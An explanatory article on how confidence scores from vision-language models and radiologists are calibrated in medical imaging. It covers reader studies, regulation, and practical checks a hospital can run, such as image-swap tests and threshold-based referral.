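A related control suggests that much of what the scores measure is how hard the question is. A simple classifier given only the question and its category, without the image or the model's answer, separated right from wrong answers on SLAKE better than the best existing score (AUROC 0.79 against 0.70). However, it qualified fewer answers for certification, 13.3% compared with 37.6% for the retrained score.

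### What readers do with a confidence score

Many products leave the threshold to the doctor, who sees the model's answer, and perhaps a confidence score, and decides how much to trust it. Low scores seem to affect users' agreement with the model more than high scores do. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), people using a breast cancer decision-support system agreed with its advice less often and took longer over their diagnoses when it displayed low confidence. High confidence did not significantly change how often they agreed, but it was associated with slightly lower diagnostic performance, possibly because people relied too much on a system that was right only about 80% of the time.

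If that pattern holds for radiologists, a displayed confidence score mainly serves to slow them down when it is low. An overconfident model rarely gives a low score. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for nearly every wrist X-ray, which would give a radiologist no reason to slow down on the images it got wrong.

Telling readers how accurate a system is overall doesn't seem to fix this. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the system had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, and this helped most when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Participants didn't report understanding the system any better. It is unclear whether this result would hold for radiologists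 under time pressure, and a hospital would also need a good way to decide which past cases count as similar.

*2-Factor Retrieval* takes a comparable approach by retrieving example images for the physician to compare with the current one. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports physicians' accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong:

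| What the physician received | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis with retrieved images | 69% | 27% |

In the right-hand column, physicians were right on only 27% of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. They did no better on those cases without any advice, so the low accuracy reflects how hard the cases were and isn't evidence of blind trust. The study can't rule out some harm from wrong advice, because the margins of error are about 15 points either way.

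A persuasive explanation may influence readers more than a number does. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study from Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with help from ChatGPT models. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, four of five readers accepted an incorrect suggestion of synovial sarcoma that came with a convincing description of the mass. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

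The same study found that readers more often made good decisions about whether to follow the model when it was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). This doesn't show that displaying confidence helps, because confident suggestions may have been right more often, and a reader who tends to accept suggestions will do well whenever they are right.

AI output also changes readers' own confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upward, but their BI-RADS category in only 9.7%. No group took a second look without AI, so part of the increase may come from looking twice. If the AI does make residents surer of the category they had already chosen, that helps when they are right but makes their errors harder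 to correct.

It is easier to show that a VLM's draft report saves radiologists time than that it improves their judgment. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that radiologists took an average of 13 minutes per CT examination when they could edit a VLM's draft, down from 26 minutes without one. They gave a low rating to the statement that the AI had found something they initially missed, and explained that they had reviewed each case carefully first. The study compared having a draft with having none, so it did not test whether the confidence expressed in the draft was useful. Radiologists who read the scan before the draft do at least form their first impression without being influenced by the model's wording.

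### Radiologists can be overconfident too

Sending a doubtful case to a radiologist helps only if the radiologist reads it better than the model, or at least recognizes when a second opinion is needed. Tzur Gueta (2026), in the ynet article *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), describes a study in the journal *Radiology* by researchers at the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopedists and pediatricians, decided whether each of 48 bone X-rays of varying difficulty showed a tumor or normal bone. On the hardest cases, about 37% of their answers were correct, while their confidence stayed at about 80%.

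Random guessing would be right half the time on a question with two answers, so these images must have been misleading, as a tumor that looks like normal bone would be. If the researchers classed images as hard because most people got them wrong, that selection also partly explains the low accuracy. The 37% covers all the participants, so radiologists alone may have done better. Even so, the gap between 37% and 80% is about as large as the gaps in many of the VLM studies.

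Arun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested three models on bone tumor X-rays and found that confidence was higher in wrong answers than in right ones, and higher when the model reported no tumor. This pattern makes it especially risky to let confident "no finding" answers skip review.

Radiologists still outscore models when the scoring takes confidence into account. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the RadLE 2.0 test gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know." Confident right answers earned the most points, and overconfidence lost points. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758. The models included Claude Fable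 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which already have successors. The score combines accuracy and confidence, so it doesn't show how much of the radiologists' lead comes from better-judged confidence.

A radiologist's calibration may also affect how much they benefit from AI. Martin (2026) analyzed all 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR, a dataset from an experiment on AI assistance with chest X-rays. Radiologists with a smaller gap between average confidence and accuracy improved more with AI, and so did those who were less accurate without it. The second association could partly be regression to the mean, since radiologists who did badly by chance without AI would tend to improve anyway. The first is harder to dismiss as a statistical artifact, and it fits the idea that people who recognize their weak spots are better at deciding when to take advice.

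Agreement between a confident model and a confident radiologist gives a hospital less reassurance than it seems to, especially if the radiologist saw the model's answer first. On films known to be deceptive, a second human reader or another type of scan would add more reassurance than the model does.

### What the rules require

Existing rules deal mostly with a system's overall performance and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. People overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine too much) and disregard the output when necessary. The Act doesn't require a confidence figure for each answer. A maker could therefore state only the system's overall accuracy, the kind of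 information that did not improve decisions in the study Wang describes.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyzes medical images. In 2024, radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued joint advice on buying AI tools and monitoring them after installation. They also discussed when a tool might be fit to work autonomously.

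A few narrow systems already work without a doctor having to interpret a percentage. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and recommends either a referral or a repeat test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it prompts the operator for new ones. ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, finalizes reports on chest X-rays only when it finds no abnormality with high confidence, and a radiologist reads all the others. In both systems, the maker fixes the threshold in advance for one type of image and a limited set of outputs, which makes the error rate much easier to measure than that of a VLM that can answer any question.

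The best clinical evidence for acting on an AI score comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial with more than 100,000 women, conventional image-analysis software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In standard practice, two radiologists read every examination. With the software, radiologists did about 44% fewer readings and detected more cancers. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so a wrongly low score could remove only the second reading.

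### Checks a hospital can run

There is little evidence of this kind for VLMs. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that most studies test algorithms alone rather than with radiologists in their normal workflow. In *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of ultrasound VLMs and judged the risk of bias to be unclear in 28. In one of the two high-risk studies, readers assessed the same cases with and without assistance in a fixed order, so some of the benefit could come from seeing the cases twice. The checks below follow from experiments on stored images, so a hospital should try them alongside normal reading before basing any decisions on them.

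A local image-swap test is the most direct way to find out whether a model's confidence depends on the film. The hospital can repeat the opposite-label and same-label swaps of Lotfinia and colleagues on its own past examinations with confirmed results, matching the films by view and recording both the answers and the stated confidence. With 100 pairs, a rate of changed answers near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, enough to spot a model that answers at random or always gives the same reply. The test needs only the model's text output, so it works with closed commercial products. The hospital has to run it on copies, away from patient records.

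Each finding needs its own test, because a model can fail on one, as several did on partly collapsed lungs, and remain useful for others. Each finding also needs its own threshold. If missing a pneumothorax is as bad as doing 200 reviews, a report of no pneumothorax should skip review only when it is at least 99.5% likely to be right. If missing an old healed fracture is as bad as doing 10, 90% is enough. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reports that letting deep learning models abstain on individual findings when the entropy of their predictions was too high cut classification errors by up to a third. The tradeoff is that radiologists must review the findings on which the models abstain. Entropy also misses confident errors, so abstention can't replace the swap test. If even one finding goes to a radiologist, the film still needs a reader, though the reader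 will know where to look first.

Referral when the image and the text disagree is the most speculative of these checks. A hospital could run an image-only classifier next to the VLM and send a film to a radiologist whenever the VLM answers "no effusion" and the classifier disagrees. The classifiers available for chest X-rays make many mistakes, but they may still be worth using. Suppose a VLM answers "no effusion" on 920 films and misses 20 effusions. The classifier is right on 68.5% of films with an effusion and 68.5% of those without. If a miss costs 50 reviews and the two systems make unrelated mistakes, the options compare as follows:

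| Policy for the 920 films | Reviews | Effusions still missed | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Review every film | 920 | 0 | 920 |
| Review only where the classifier disagrees | about 297 | about 6 | about 612 |

The policy is still the cheapest, even though about 283 of its 297 reviews are false alarms. But this assumes that the VLM's mistakes and the classifier's are unrelated, and a faint effusion that the VLM misses will often be hard for the classifier to detect too. If the classifier catches fewer than 8 of the VLM's 20 misses, reviewing every film becomes cheaper again. Before adopting the policy, a hospital can count the findings that both models missed in its own past cases.

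Software can catch some disagreements without a second model by referring any case where the explanation mentions a missing or unreadable image but the diagnosis field names a disease. Asking the model whether it is sure is a poor check because the model may change a correct answer.
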